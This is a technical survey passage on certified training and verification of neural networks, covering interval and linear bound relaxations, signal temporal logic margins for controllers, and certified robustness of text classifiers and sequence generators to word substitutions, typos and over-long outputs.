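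Neither SABR nor MTL-IBP has a sound training loss. In the three-class example, L_adv is 0.46 and L_ver is 1.46, so MTL-IBP with a = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.56. The true worst-case loss could be well above that, so a low training loss does not prove that the worst-case loss is low. This does not weaken the final guarantee, because test inputs need new proofs anyway. Even a sound L_ver covers only the training inputs, and only for the network's weights at that step. After training, a complete verifier such as MN-BaB checks each test input by branch-and-bound, with tighter bounds than those used in training. However, if a or λ is too small, the verifier may run out of time before it reaches an answer.

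### Why looser bounds can train better networks

CROWN is usually no better than IBP for training, even though its bounds are much tighter on ordinary networks. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same digit classifier once with each of five relaxations, then certified each resulting network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured each relaxation's tightness separately, on an ordinarily trained network, by how many inputs it could certify as the radius grew, so higher numbers mean tighter bounds.

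| Relaxation | Treatment of unstable ReLUs | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | box | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | box, but with exact linear layers | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (β = 1 throughout) | CROWN's lines, with IBP limits for hidden neurons | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | two parallel lines | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | lower slope of 0 or 1 | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network. With the weights that let IBP certify the most inputs, hBox therefore certifies at least as many. A perfect optimiser would do at least as well with hBox as with IBP, so hBox's lower score must come from the optimisation.

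This argument does not apply to CROWN, which is looser than IBP on some networks. For a digit classifier trained with IBP, Zhang and colleagues found a verified error at ε = 0.3 of 10.68% under IBP but 65.26% under CROWN.

Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons why tighter relaxations are hard to optimise. One is discontinuity, meaning that a tiny change in a weight can make the loss jump. Consider a neuron with one adjustable weight w:

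**y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1]**

For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum of y is 1, and IBP finds it. CROWN's lower bound depends on the slope it uses. If w is zero or negative, CROWN uses slope 0 and also gets 1. If w is just above zero, it switches to slope 1, and the bound drops to w. Suppose w is 0.1 and the goal of training is to raise this bound. The gradient points towards larger w, even though reducing w by 0.1 would lift the bound from 0.1 to 1. In a large network, such a jump can occur at any neuron whose input limits are equally far from zero. The bounds from hBox jump when a neuron changes between stable and unstable.

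The other proposed reason is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bounds become as the weights change. If the first layer's weights move in a fixed direction, IBP's bounds change piecewise linearly. In CROWN and DeepZ, the upper line has slope u/(u − l), which depends on the weights, and each layer multiplies more of these fractions together, so the bounds become ratios of polynomials. For a network with three linear layers of 100 neurons, the degree could in principle reach 60,000. Such a function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

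Of the five relaxations, only IBP is both continuous and insensitive, and it gave the highest certified accuracy in five of six combinations of dataset and network. That pattern fits the explanation, but five relaxations are too few to separate the effects of the two properties. To test discontinuity more directly, Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP by widening every interval before each ReLU. One version always added the full extra width, while others added a smaller amount that jumped as the bounds changed. At one setting, the smooth version reached 80.0% certified accuracy, and a version with few jumps reached 81.8% because its bounds were tighter. The version with the most jumps also had tighter bounds than the smooth version, but it reached only 57.0%.

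The researchers also tried to repair the existing relaxations. For example, keeping CROWN's lower slope at 1 removed the jumps from switching slopes but created new ones. None of the repaired versions they tested beat IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) smooth the loss without changing the relaxation. They replace the loss at the current weights with its average over nearby weights drawn from a normal distribution. This turns a jump into a slope that gradient descent can follow, and they prove that the smoothed loss is differentiable everywhere. A distribution that is too narrow leaves the bad local minima in place, and one that is too wide removes the useful ones as well.

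This average cannot be computed exactly for a real network, but two methods estimate its gradient. PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) adds random changes to the weights, subtracts the same changes, and compares the resulting losses. It works even with relaxations that have no usable gradient. RGS (randomised gradient smoothing) averages the ordinary gradients at nearby weights. RGS needs as few as two samples and runs up to 40 times faster, but it is not guaranteed to recover the smoothed gradient where the loss jumps.

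They tested both methods on a small digit classifier at ε = 0.1 and certified every network with the same complete verifier. The table gives the certified accuracy.

| Relaxation in training | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| CROWN | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

IBP outperforms CROWN with ordinary gradients, so the paradox does not depend on certifying each network with its own relaxation. Smoothing reverses the order, which supports the view that the shape of the loss limited CROWN's performance. The PGPE column is weaker evidence than it looks, because those runs started from adversarially trained networks and part of the reversal comes from IBP getting worse.

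The benefit depends on the radius and the size of the network. At the larger standard radius on CIFAR-10, ordinary IBP training beat CROWN with PGPE, by 25.72% to 22.19%. At the smaller radius, CROWN with RGS beat MTL-IBP on the same medium-sized networks. However, CROWN took too much computation to run on the 17-million-parameter network that the leading methods use, and MTL-IBP's result on that network was better than all the smoothed results. IBP therefore remains the usual choice. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) attributes this to how well it optimises, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that the leading methods still rely on it.

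### What changes with a sequence

All these experiments used networks that read one image and give one answer. The same losses apply to an unrolled recurrent network, but every step shares the same weights. Training can tighten the bounds in one layer of an image classifier and leave the other layers as they are, whereas any change to the recurrent matrix alters how the box grows at every step. Xie and Alanwar note that earlier analyses of IBP's looseness concern network depth, while theirs concerns sequence length.

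Suppose each step multiplies the width of the box by g. After T steps, the width has grown by a factor of g^T, whose derivative with respect to g is T·g^(T−1). With g = 1.2, as in the rotating recurrence in the previous section, 50 steps give a factor of about 9,100 and a derivative of about 380,000. With g = 0.8, the derivative is less than 0.001. The gradient from the end of a long sequence can therefore be very large or almost zero.

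Ordinary recurrent training has a similar problem when the hidden states themselves grow or shrink. With IBP, the box can expand even while the states contract, as in the rotating recurrence, so L_ver can explode in a network whose ordinary loss stays stable. Shi and colleagues' initialisation sets the factor to 1 at the start of training, but small changes after that have a larger effect over a long sequence. A factor of 1.05 widens a box by 41% over seven layers and more than elevenfold over 50 steps.

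*T4V*, by Lin, Ivanov and colleagues, also compares a network's layers to the steps of a dynamical system, and proposes a way to slow the growth of the box. If all the weights in each layer of a linear chain have the same sign, no contributions cancel, so IBP can take absolute values at every layer and still produce a box as tight as if the layers were merged into one. The paper therefore adds a penalty on negative weights to the training loss. On image classifiers, this made verification much easier and reduced accuracy only slightly, but accuracy fell sharply when the penalty was too strong. In a recurrent network, the penalty would also restrict how the state can evolve, since a matrix without negative entries cannot perform the 45-degree rotation in the example.

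## Turning a temporal formula into a number that can be bounded

For a classifier, certified training raises a lower bound on the difference between two scores. A temporal formula has no scores to compare, so training can use the satisfaction margin from signal temporal logic (STL) instead. A bound on this margin can be computed directly from bounds on the states of a trace.

### Computing the margin

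A basic statement in STL has the form f(s) ≥ 0, so its margin at step t is the value of f at that step. In the rules for the operators, a minimum stands for "every" and a maximum for "some". Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, use these definitions:

| Formula | Margin at step t |
|---|---|
| f(s) ≥ 0 | f(s(t)) |
| p and q | the smaller of the two margins at t |
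| p or q | the larger of the two margins at t |
| G[a,b] p | the smallest margin of p from t+a to t+b |
| F[a,b] p | the largest margin of p from t+a to t+b |
| p U[a,b] q | for each step t′ from t+a to t+b, take the smallest of q's margin at t′ and p's margins from t up to t′−1; then take the largest result |

Negating a formula changes the sign of its margin. If the margin is exactly zero, the negated formula's margin is also zero, so we can't tell from the margin which of the two is true.

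Suppose the charging robot can dock within 1 metre of its charger and must always reach the charger within the next two steps. Over a trace of six states, the rule is G[0,3] F[0,2] charge.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from charger (m) | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Margin of charge | 0.5 | −1 | −2 | 0.2 | −1.5 | 0.6 |
| Margin of F[0,2] charge | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | | |

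The smallest number in the last row is 0.2, so the robot obeys the rule with a margin of 0.2 metres. This value comes from step 3, where the robot docks with 0.2 metres to spare. The rule would still hold if every position moved by less than 0.2 metres, because a minimum or maximum never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs.

The last two cells are empty because their windows would run past the end of the trace. Hashemi and colleagues find the horizon a formula needs by adding the ends of its nested intervals, here 3 + 2 = 5. Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone (2023), in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, instead fill such gaps by repeating the last value. This is convenient in training, but in a proof it would mean guessing future values.

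"Until" can combine quantities measured in different units. Suppose the robot must keep some battery life until it charges, and it has 0.4 hours left at step 1 and 0.1 hours at step 2. Counting from step 1, the best choice is to wait for the charge at step 3, which has a margin of 0.2 metres. The overall margin is the smallest of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, which is 0.1 hours. If the battery were measured in minutes, the three numbers would be 0.2, 24 and 6, and the margin would be 0.2 metres. The choice of units never changes the margin's sign, but here it changes which quantity training works on.

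### A lower bound for every trace at once

When the starting state can vary over an input set, bound propagation encloses the possible states at each step, which gives a lower limit on the value of every basic statement. Replacing the exact values with these lower limits and applying the same minima and maxima gives a lower limit on the margin of every trace that starts in the set.

Raising an input to a minimum or maximum never lowers the result, so valid limits for the parts of a formula give a valid limit for the whole. This holds at every step from the basic statements up to the full formula. "Not" reverses the order, so the lower limit for "not p" is minus the upper limit for p. Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions*, carry both limits through the formula and prove that the true margin always lies between them.

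In the example, suppose the robot's position is uncertain by 0.05 metres at step 1, 0.10 at step 2, and so on. At step 3 it could be 0.95 metres from the charger, so the lower limit for "charge" there is 0.05. The lower limits for the four windows are 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.35, which proves the rule with a bound of 0.05. If the uncertainty grew twice as fast, the limit at step 3 would be −0.1, and so would the bound. The proof would then fail, even if the real robot always docked in time and the box was just too wide.

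A certified training loss follows from the bound:

**loss = max(0, γ − lower bound on the margin)**

Here γ is a positive target. Leung and colleagues use the same form of loss on the margin of a single trace. With γ = 0.1, the two bounds above give losses of 0.05 and 0.2. Any loss below γ proves that the formula holds for that input set and the current weights. Gradients pass from the loss through the minima and maxima to the bounds on the states, and from there to the controller's weights. As with a classifier, the designer adds an ordinary loss for the task.

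Each minimum or maximum usually passes the gradient to only one input, so the gradient can reach very few time steps. In the example, it reaches only step 3 of the six.

### Why "eventually" is harder to bound than "always"

For "always", working with separate lower limits for each step loses nothing. Write m_t(x) for the margin at step t on the trace that starts from x. The two minima can trade places:

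**min over x of (min over t of m_t(x)) = min over t of (min over x of m_t(x))**

In a table with a row for each trace and a column for each step, both sides of the equation are the smallest number, found by rows on one side and by columns on the other. If the lower bound for each step is exact, so is the bound for "always". The same argument applies to "and".

"Eventually" takes a maximum over steps, and a maximum cannot trade places with a minimum:

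**min over x of (max over t of m_t(x)) ≥ max over t of (min over x of m_t(x))**

The left side is the true worst margin and the right side is the bound. Two traces are enough to separate them:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Margin of "eventually" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Trace B | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Lower limit at each step | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Both traces satisfy the formula with a margin of 1, but the bound is −1 even though the limit at each step is exact. The formula can be satisfied at a different step in each trace, whereas the bound is positive only if a single step works for all of them. A robot that docks and stays docked will often pass this stricter test, since all its traces are docked at the later steps. A robot that docks briefly and leaves may fail it. This problem can arise in every window of the charging rule, because each window contains an "eventually".

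The cause is the same one that made IBP loose inside a network. An interval of [−1, 1] at each step allows a third trace, with −1 at both steps, that the system cannot produce. Baird and colleagues identify a class of formulas whose bounds are exact for such boxes. These formulas contain no "not", and no basic statement's value falls when a coordinate rises, so the lowest corner of every box is the worst case at every step. The bounds can still be loose for the system, because the boxes may include traces it cannot produce, such as the third one.

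The loss of precision depends on the problem. Baird and colleagues simulated an object moving along a line under disturbances, with a formula that combined "eventually" and "always". Their interval for the margin was exact at 107 of 119 time steps and at most 10% too wide at 116. Computing it took 1.4 milliseconds, compared with 15 for the exact interval. This was a mild test, because the disturbances changed each coordinate by at most 0.001 per step.

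A drone simulation gave a larger gap. *pacSTL* (Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) required the drone to climb above 0.85 metres within a second and stay there, never exceed 1.5 metres, and avoid moving and turning fast at the same time. Its reachable sets are computed from sampled flights, with a statistical guarantee that they contain about 91% of new ones. The margin computed from these sets lay in [0.035, 0.131]. An interval estimated directly from the margins of sampled flights was narrower, at [0.063, 0.120], even though its guarantee covered about 98% of flights. Both intervals are positive, but the lower limit from the sets is 44% lower. Some of that difference comes from the shape of the sets, so "eventually" cannot account for all of it.

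### Recovering the lost precision

Splitting the input set lets the bound for "eventually" rely on different steps for different traces. Suppose a starting value x in [−1, 1] gives a margin of 0.5 + x at step 1 and 0.5 − x at step 2. The larger margin is always at least 0.5, but the bound is only −0.5 because it is the larger of the two steps' lower bounds, which are both −0.5. After a split at x = 0, the margin is at least 0.5 at step 1 for the right half and at step 2 for the left half, so the bound rises to 0.5 on both halves.

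Small enough pieces will always work if the margins are continuous, the true worst margin is positive, and the bounds tighten as the pieces shrink. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses splitting to train neural certificates that a random system will reach its goal safely. The loss adds up violations of the certificate's conditions over a partition of the state space, and a loss of zero guarantees that the certificate is valid. However, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

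The designer can also fix the time of the event. Requiring the robot to be at the charger at step 3 guarantees F[0,5] charge, and this stricter rule contains no maximum to loosen the bound. But a controller that arrives at step 4 now fails, even though it satisfies the original formula. A compromise is to split the input set and give each piece its own arrival time, so that robots starting farther away have longer to get there.

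A linear relaxation can sometimes keep enough of the dependence between steps to avoid both changes. The maximum of two margins a and b is

**max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)**

If a − b can take either sign, CROWN replaces the ReLU with a line of slope α that lies below it, so the lower bound becomes the weighted average αa + (1 − α)b. In the example with x, a slope of 1/2 cancels x and gives exactly 0.5 without a split. CROWN's standard rule would choose slope 1 and get only −0.5, while α-CROWN can search for the better slope. For traces A and B, even the best average is 0, so a verifier would still have to split.

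### One network for formula, controller and environment

Hashemi and colleagues take this idea further and turn the entire formula into a ReLU network, which they call STL2NN. It has no trained weights. Each maximum of two values uses four ReLUs:

**max(a, b) = ½ [ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(−a − b) + ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)]**

The minimum is the same except that the last two terms have minus signs. For longer windows, the network compares values in pairs, then compares the results in pairs until one value remains. Its depth therefore grows with the logarithm of the trace's length.

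The 100-step charging rule with k = 10 has 91 windows of 11 steps. Finding the maximum in each window takes ten comparisons, and finding the minimum over all windows takes another 90, for a total of 1,000 comparisons, or 4,000 ReLUs. A chain of comparisons would be 100 rounds deep, but the tournament takes 11 rounds, four for the windows and seven for the minimum. The basic statements must be linear. The distance condition for a robot on a line can meet this requirement because it is the minimum of two linear expressions, r − (p − c) and r + (p − c).

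Hashemi and colleagues then unroll the controller and a model of the environment, adding neurons that copy every earlier state forward to the formula. The combined network takes a starting state and returns the margin of its trace, so an ordinary verifier only has to prove that the output is positive over the input set. If the controller and the environment model contain only linear layers and ReLUs, a complete verifier can in principle decide whether this is true, even when the formula includes "eventually". *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) likewise rewrites logical formulas as a single inequality f(x) > 0, which is the form α,β-CROWN proves.

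This encoding suits linear relaxations and branch-and-bound better than IBP. Suppose a lies in [0.5, 1] and b in [−1, 0.2]. The larger of the two lower limits, 0.5, is the exact lower limit of max(a, b). If IBP processes b + ReLU(a − b) as ordinary layers, it adds the lower limit of b, −1, to the lower limit of the ReLU, 0.3, and gets −0.7. A training program that uses IBP should therefore apply minima and maxima directly to the limits.

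For networks with other activations, Hashemi and colleagues propose a proof based on samples. They compute a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the margin can change as the starting state moves. If L is 4 and every starting state lies within 0.05 of a sample, the margin at any starting state differs from the margin at the nearest sample by at most 0.2. If the margin is above 0.2 at every sample, the formula therefore holds for every starting state. Sampling this densely is practical only when the state has few variables.

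### Smooth minima and maxima

Many training methods replace minima and maxima with smooth functions, so that the gradient reaches more than one step. Leung and colleagues offer two kinds. For the maximum, they are:

**log-sum-exp: (1/β) ln(e^(βa) + e^(βb) + …)**

**weighted average: (a·e^(βa) + b·e^(βb) + …) / (e^(βa) + e^(βb) + …)**

Changing the sign of β turns either smooth maximum into a smooth minimum. Both approach the exact value as β grows, and Leung and colleagues suggest raising β during training.

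For a sound lower bound, the smooth version must never exceed the exact one. Log-sum-exp overestimates the maximum and underestimates the minimum, so it is safe for "always" but not for "eventually". With β = 10 and margins of −0.05 at two steps, it gives "eventually" a margin of about +0.02, although neither step satisfies the formula. A weighted average lies between the smallest and largest values, so it never exceeds the maximum but can exceed the minimum. A sound lower bound can therefore use log-sum-exp for minima and a weighted average for maxima.

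Replacing ReLU with a smooth function in the ReLU formulas gives the same pair of approximations. Slides from Toyota Research Institute of North America list softplus and swish as smooth replacements. Softplus lies above ReLU, so using it in min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a) gives a value below the minimum. Swish lies below ReLU, so using it in the formula for the maximum gives a value below the maximum. For two values, the softplus result is exactly log-sum-exp and the swish result is exactly the weighted average.

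Even sound smoothing can underestimate the margin. With log-sum-exp, the minimum of n values can be underestimated by up to ln(n)/β, which for the 91 windows of the charging rule is 0.45 with β = 10 and 0.045 with β = 100. The weighted average has a different problem, which is that it can rise when one of the margins falls. With β = 1 and margins of 3 and 0, lowering the 0 to −1 raises the average from 2.86 to 2.93. Training could therefore push the robot farther from the charger at a step when it is already far away.

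As with SABR and MTL-IBP, an unsound training loss does not invalidate a later proof, as long as the verifier uses exact minima and maxima.

### True, false or unknown

Baird and colleagues convert a margin's interval into one of three answers: "true" if the whole interval is at least zero, "false" if it is entirely negative, and "undefined" otherwise. "False" therefore means that every trace violates the formula. If some starting states satisfy the formula and others violate it, the answer is "undefined" even with exact bounds.

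*Confidence-Based Signal Temporal Logic and Application to Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto, 2026) uses reachable sets to evaluate formulas as true, false or unknown, without computing a margin. A statement such as "the car is in region V" is true if the whole set lies inside V, false if the set lies entirely outside, and unknown if it crosses the edge. A formula can still be true or false when parts of it are unknown. For example, "false and unknown" is false, and F[0,100] p is true if the whole set satisfies p at time 2, even if p is unknown at other times.

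Their program labels each unknown value with the sets that caused it, then recomputes only those sets with smaller time steps. If the cause is a trace that ends too soon, the program extends the horizon instead. In one example, this was seven times faster than refining without the labels. But smaller time steps would not settle traces A and B, because the exact set at each step contains both a good state and a bad one. Settling them requires splitting the starting states.

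When some uncertainty remains, it may still be possible to put a lower bound on the probability that a system obeys its formula. Besset and colleagues considered a car driven by a neural network, with random errors in its steering and throttle. They found a region of error values in which the car provably obeys its formula, and the errors fall in that region with a probability of at least 0.853. Based on random simulations, the actual probability that the car obeys the formula is about 0.98.

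### Losses on sampled traces

Most training with STL uses no bounds. It runs the system from sampled starting states, computes the margin of each trace, and adjusts the weights to raise the margin. Leung and colleagues' tool, stlcg, made this easy by writing the margin as a computation graph in PyTorch. The graph processes the trace backwards, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the trace's length for "always" and "eventually", and at most with the square of the length for "until".

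A sampled margin is only an upper bound on the worst margin, much as the loss found by attacking a classifier is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. An average over traces is even less informative about the worst case, because it can be positive when one trace violates the specification. For example, nine traces with a margin of 1 and one with a margin of −2 have an average of 0.7. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) trains a controller on such an average, although the controller also has a final layer that enforces safety constraints on each action.

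*STLnet* (Ma, Gao and colleagues) trains sequence predictors with corrected examples instead of a margin. When the network, called the student, predicts a trace that violates the formula, a "teacher" algorithm finds the nearest trace that satisfies it. For example, if the formula requires every value to be at least 1 and at least one of the last three to be at most 5, the teacher changes the prediction (0, 6.1, 7.2, 0.5) to (1, 6.1, 7.2, 1). The student's loss combines the prediction's distance from the real data with its distance from the corrected trace.

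On six artificial datasets, each with its own rule, ordinary LSTMs satisfied the rules in 0.84% to 92% of predictions, and STLnet students in 62% to 98%. The lowest rate rose from 0.84% to 76%, but the rate for a rule about rare events rose only from 60% to 62%. Applying the teacher's correction to the final output brought every rate to 100%. The correction guarantees this for any input, but only because the rule concerns numbers that the program can edit. A robot's controller cannot edit the robot's future positions.

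To find the nearest valid trace, the teacher expands the formula into a list of alternatives, each giving an allowed range for every step. The 100-step charging rule would produce 11^91 alternatives before simplification, a 95-digit number. In the NeurIPS reviews of *STLnet* (2020), one reviewer doubted that the method would scale to formulas with many statements. Another objected that on finite traces with discrete steps, STL reduces to logic without temporal operators, for which similar teachers already existed. The same reduction allows STL2NN to build a formula out of ReLUs.

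In *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) applied formal proof to the loss itself. They defined a smooth margin and its derivative in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and generated the training code from those definitions. The method handles every STL operator and unevenly sampled traces. Isabelle checked that the derivative is correct and that the margin's sign is correct in the limit as the smoothing goes to zero. Because GradSTL uses log-sum-exp for both minima and maxima, the sign can still be wrong at any fixed amount of smoothing, as in the "eventually" example with two margins of −0.05.

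In their case study, a medical robot has 50 seconds to fetch medicine, take it to a patient's bed and return to its dock without hitting the furniture. The optimiser adjusted 50 points along a single path for 500 rounds, until the path satisfied the formula. The proofs guarantee that the code evaluates the formula as defined at those 50 points. A network trained with the same code could still violate the formula from a starting state that training never sampled. Ruling that out would require bounds over the whole input set.

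## Recurrent models that read and produce sequences

Text was an early test of certified training on sequences. A text classifier should give the same answer when a word is misspelled or replaced by a synonym. Models that generate text are harder to bound because their output is also fed back to them as input.

### Replacing every word with a similar one

An ordinarily trained classifier labelled a film review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but switched to positive when "discovered" replaced "found". Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained classifiers to withstand such changes. They allowed up to eight substitutes for each word, and any number of words can change at once. A typical review in the IMDB dataset of film reviews has about 10^31 variants, and the review with the most has 10^271.

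Giving all similar words the same internal representation might make bounds unnecessary, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings. If every word had to match its neighbours, and they had to match theirs, 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary would end up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Jia and colleagues instead put a box around each word and its substitutes. A network represents a word as a vector, so the box runs from the smallest to the largest value in each coordinate. If "good" is (0.9, 0.2), "great" is (1.0, 0.6) and "fine" is (0.5, 0.3), the box is [0.5, 1.0] × [0.2, 0.6]. It contains the corner (0.5, 0.6), which isn't close to any of the three words. To reduce this empty space, they pass each standard word vector through a small trainable layer before drawing the box, so training can rearrange the words to fit boxes better. Without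 this step, none of their convolutional networks got above 52.2% certified accuracy on development data.

IBP then carries the boxes through the network. Some of the networks also use attention, which uses the words' scores to assign them weights that add up to 1. IBP finds the upper limit on a word's weight by setting that word's score as high as possible and every other score as low as possible. For two words with scores anywhere in [0, 1], each weight can range from 0.27 to 0.73. The upper limits add up to 1.46 because IBP again combines extremes that cannot occur together.

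The training loss and the gradual growth of the boxes are the same as for images. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered the convolutional network's certified accuracy by 5 percentage points.

The table shows results on 1,000 test reviews. The attack is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered reviews and repeatedly changes and combines them. The true share of reviews that a network classifies correctly under every substitution lies between the values in the last two columns.

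| Network | Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Convolutional | with random substitutions | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| Convolutional | certified | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| LSTM | ordinary | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| LSTM | with random substitutions | 0.0% | 33.0% |
| LSTM | certified | 63.0% | 64.7% |

After certified training, the two columns nearly match, so IBP's bounds are almost as tight as they could be on these networks. The LSTM still scores about 11 points lower than the convolutional network. Jia and colleagues suggest that its bounds loosen over the sequence of steps, which can be hundreds of words long. But the attack also succeeds more often on the LSTM, so loose bounds in the final proof don't fully explain its lower score. Over-regularisation during training is a more likely cause.

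Certified training lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. The network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking them took over three hours.

Models with attention can also be certified. One reached 72.4% certified accuracy on SNLI, a dataset where a network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The substitutions could change only the second sentence.

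### A limited number of typos

If only three characters of a sentence may be mistyped, one box per character is a poor input set, because it allows every character to change at once. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, therefore use a different shape. They list every sentence with exactly one typo, and write each as the original vector x plus a displacement d. For up to three typos, they enclose the input set in the smallest convex shape that contains x and all the points x + 3d. A sentence with three typos lies inside it, because

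**x + d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = ⅓(x + 3d₁) + ⅓(x + 3d₂) + ⅓(x + 3d₃)**

They find the range of a neuron in the first layer by running each corner of this shape through the layer and taking the neuron's lowest and highest values. IBP handles the later layers as usual.

Suppose a sentence has 50 characters, each represented by a number, and up to three typos can each change one number by 1. If a neuron adds up all 50 numbers, a box allows the sum to rise by 50 because it lets every number change at once, while the stretched corners give the correct limit of 3. If a neuron takes only one of the numbers as input, the stretched corners allow that number to rise by 3, although a typo can raise it by only 1.

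The input sets are small enough that Huang and colleagues could also check every variant one by one. Their largest set, for up to three typos in a sentence from a film review, contained 1,436,026 variants. The networks were small convolutional ones, and a typo could replace a character only with its neighbour on the keyboard. Under these conditions the results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy over all variants |
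|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| certified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Adversarial training appears to work when the network is tested against one attack, but checking every variant reveals errors that the attack missed. For example, changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" turned a negative label positive. The adversarially trained network would have ranked first if it had been tested only against the attack.

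Certified training made much less difference for synonyms, where no test sentence had more than 5,136 variants. It reached 76.5% accuracy over all variants and 81.7% clean accuracy, compared with 74.6% and 85.0% for adversarial training. When the input set is small, an attack covers much of it, and a designer can test it exhaustively. The advantage of bounds grows with the number of variants, since IBP needs about two runs of the network however many there are.

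Huang and colleagues left recurrent networks to later work and warned that the bounds would probably loosen in deeper models. They also found that adjusting word vectors before training, to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart, let IBP verify up to 33.2% more examples.

### Models in continuous time

Neural differential equations are better suited than networks with fixed steps to measurements that arrive at irregular times, as blood pressure readings often do. In these models, a network computes how fast a hidden state is changing, and a numerical solver uses that rate to compute the state at later times. GAINS, a 2023 method, brought certified training to these models and was tested on time-series forecasting, among other tasks.

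The solver usually picks its own step sizes, taking shorter steps where the state changes quickly. Two inputs from the same input set can therefore follow different sequences of steps, so one unrolled network doesn't cover both, a problem that ordinary recurrent networks don't have. GAINS restricts the solver to a discrete set of step sizes, so that many of these sequences share the same time points and the method can bound them together.

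### When outputs become inputs

A text generator scores every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Under greedy decoding, it picks the highest-scoring token and feeds that token's vector into the next step. It stops when it picks a special end token.

The model picks only the highest-scoring token at each step. If two tokens score 2.00 and 1.99, a tiny change to the input can reverse their order, and the next step then receives a different vector. The rest of the text can then be entirely different, even if the hidden state barely moved. A classifier makes such a choice only once, after its last step.

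In *Knowing When to Stop*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied how a small change to the input can make a model write too much. Long outputs waste computation, so an attacker could use them to overload a paid translation service. The specification requires the model to pick the end token within K steps for every input in a given set. In temporal logic, this is F[1,K] end.

To look for violations, Wang and colleagues altered 100 German sentences and gave them to a large English translation model. The model's translations of the original sentences had at most 75 tokens. They tried 10,000 random alterations of each sentence. When up to 30% of the tokens could change, only 79 of the million translations were longer than 100 tokens, but the longest translation in all their random searches had 312 tokens and came from a six-token sentence. A directed search that followed the model's gradients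 altered a sentence about handing a weapon over a fence so that the model wrote "names" over and over. Once a model has written the same word several times, its own output can cause it to continue repeating that word.

Making an image-captioning model produce overly long captions proved much harder. Wang and colleagues attacked the model on 500 images and found only one caption above the training limit of 20 words, which had 25. From the search alone, they could not tell whether the model was robust or the attack was weak.

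### Proving that a caption ends

To settle such questions, Wang and colleagues wrote the whole generator as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU needs one 0-or-1 variable to record which side of zero its input is on. Their new step was to encode the choice of token.

Let o_y be the score of token y, and let d_y be 1 if the model picks y and 0 otherwise. Interval bounds provide a lower limit l_y for each score and an upper limit u for all of them. The program adds a variable m for the highest score, with these constraints:

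**m ≥ o_y for every token y**

**m ≤ o_y + (u − l_y)(1 − d_y) for every token y**

**the d_y add up to 1**

Suppose three tokens score 2, 1.5 and 0.3, and all scores lie between −5 and 5. The first constraint makes m at least 2. If the program picks the first token, the second constraint requires m to be at most 2, so m is 2. If it picks the second token, m must be at most 1.5, which contradicts the first constraint. For the tokens it does not pick, the second constraint has 10 added to its right side, so it has no effect. The program can therefore pick only the token with the highest score.

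The next input is the sum of d_y times the vector of y, which is linear in the d_y. The program can thus copy the same constraints for each of K steps. It then searches for the input that makes this number as large as possible:

**min over steps t of (highest score of any other token at t − score of the end token at t)**

If the maximum is positive, some input prevents the end token from being chosen at any step, so the text is too long; if it is negative, no such input exists. This maximum is the satisfaction margin of F[1,K] end with its sign reversed. Separate bounds at each step lose precision on "eventually", but the program does not, because it represents each token choice exactly. The method is complete if the solver has enough time, but every ReLU and every possible token at every step adds a binary variable.

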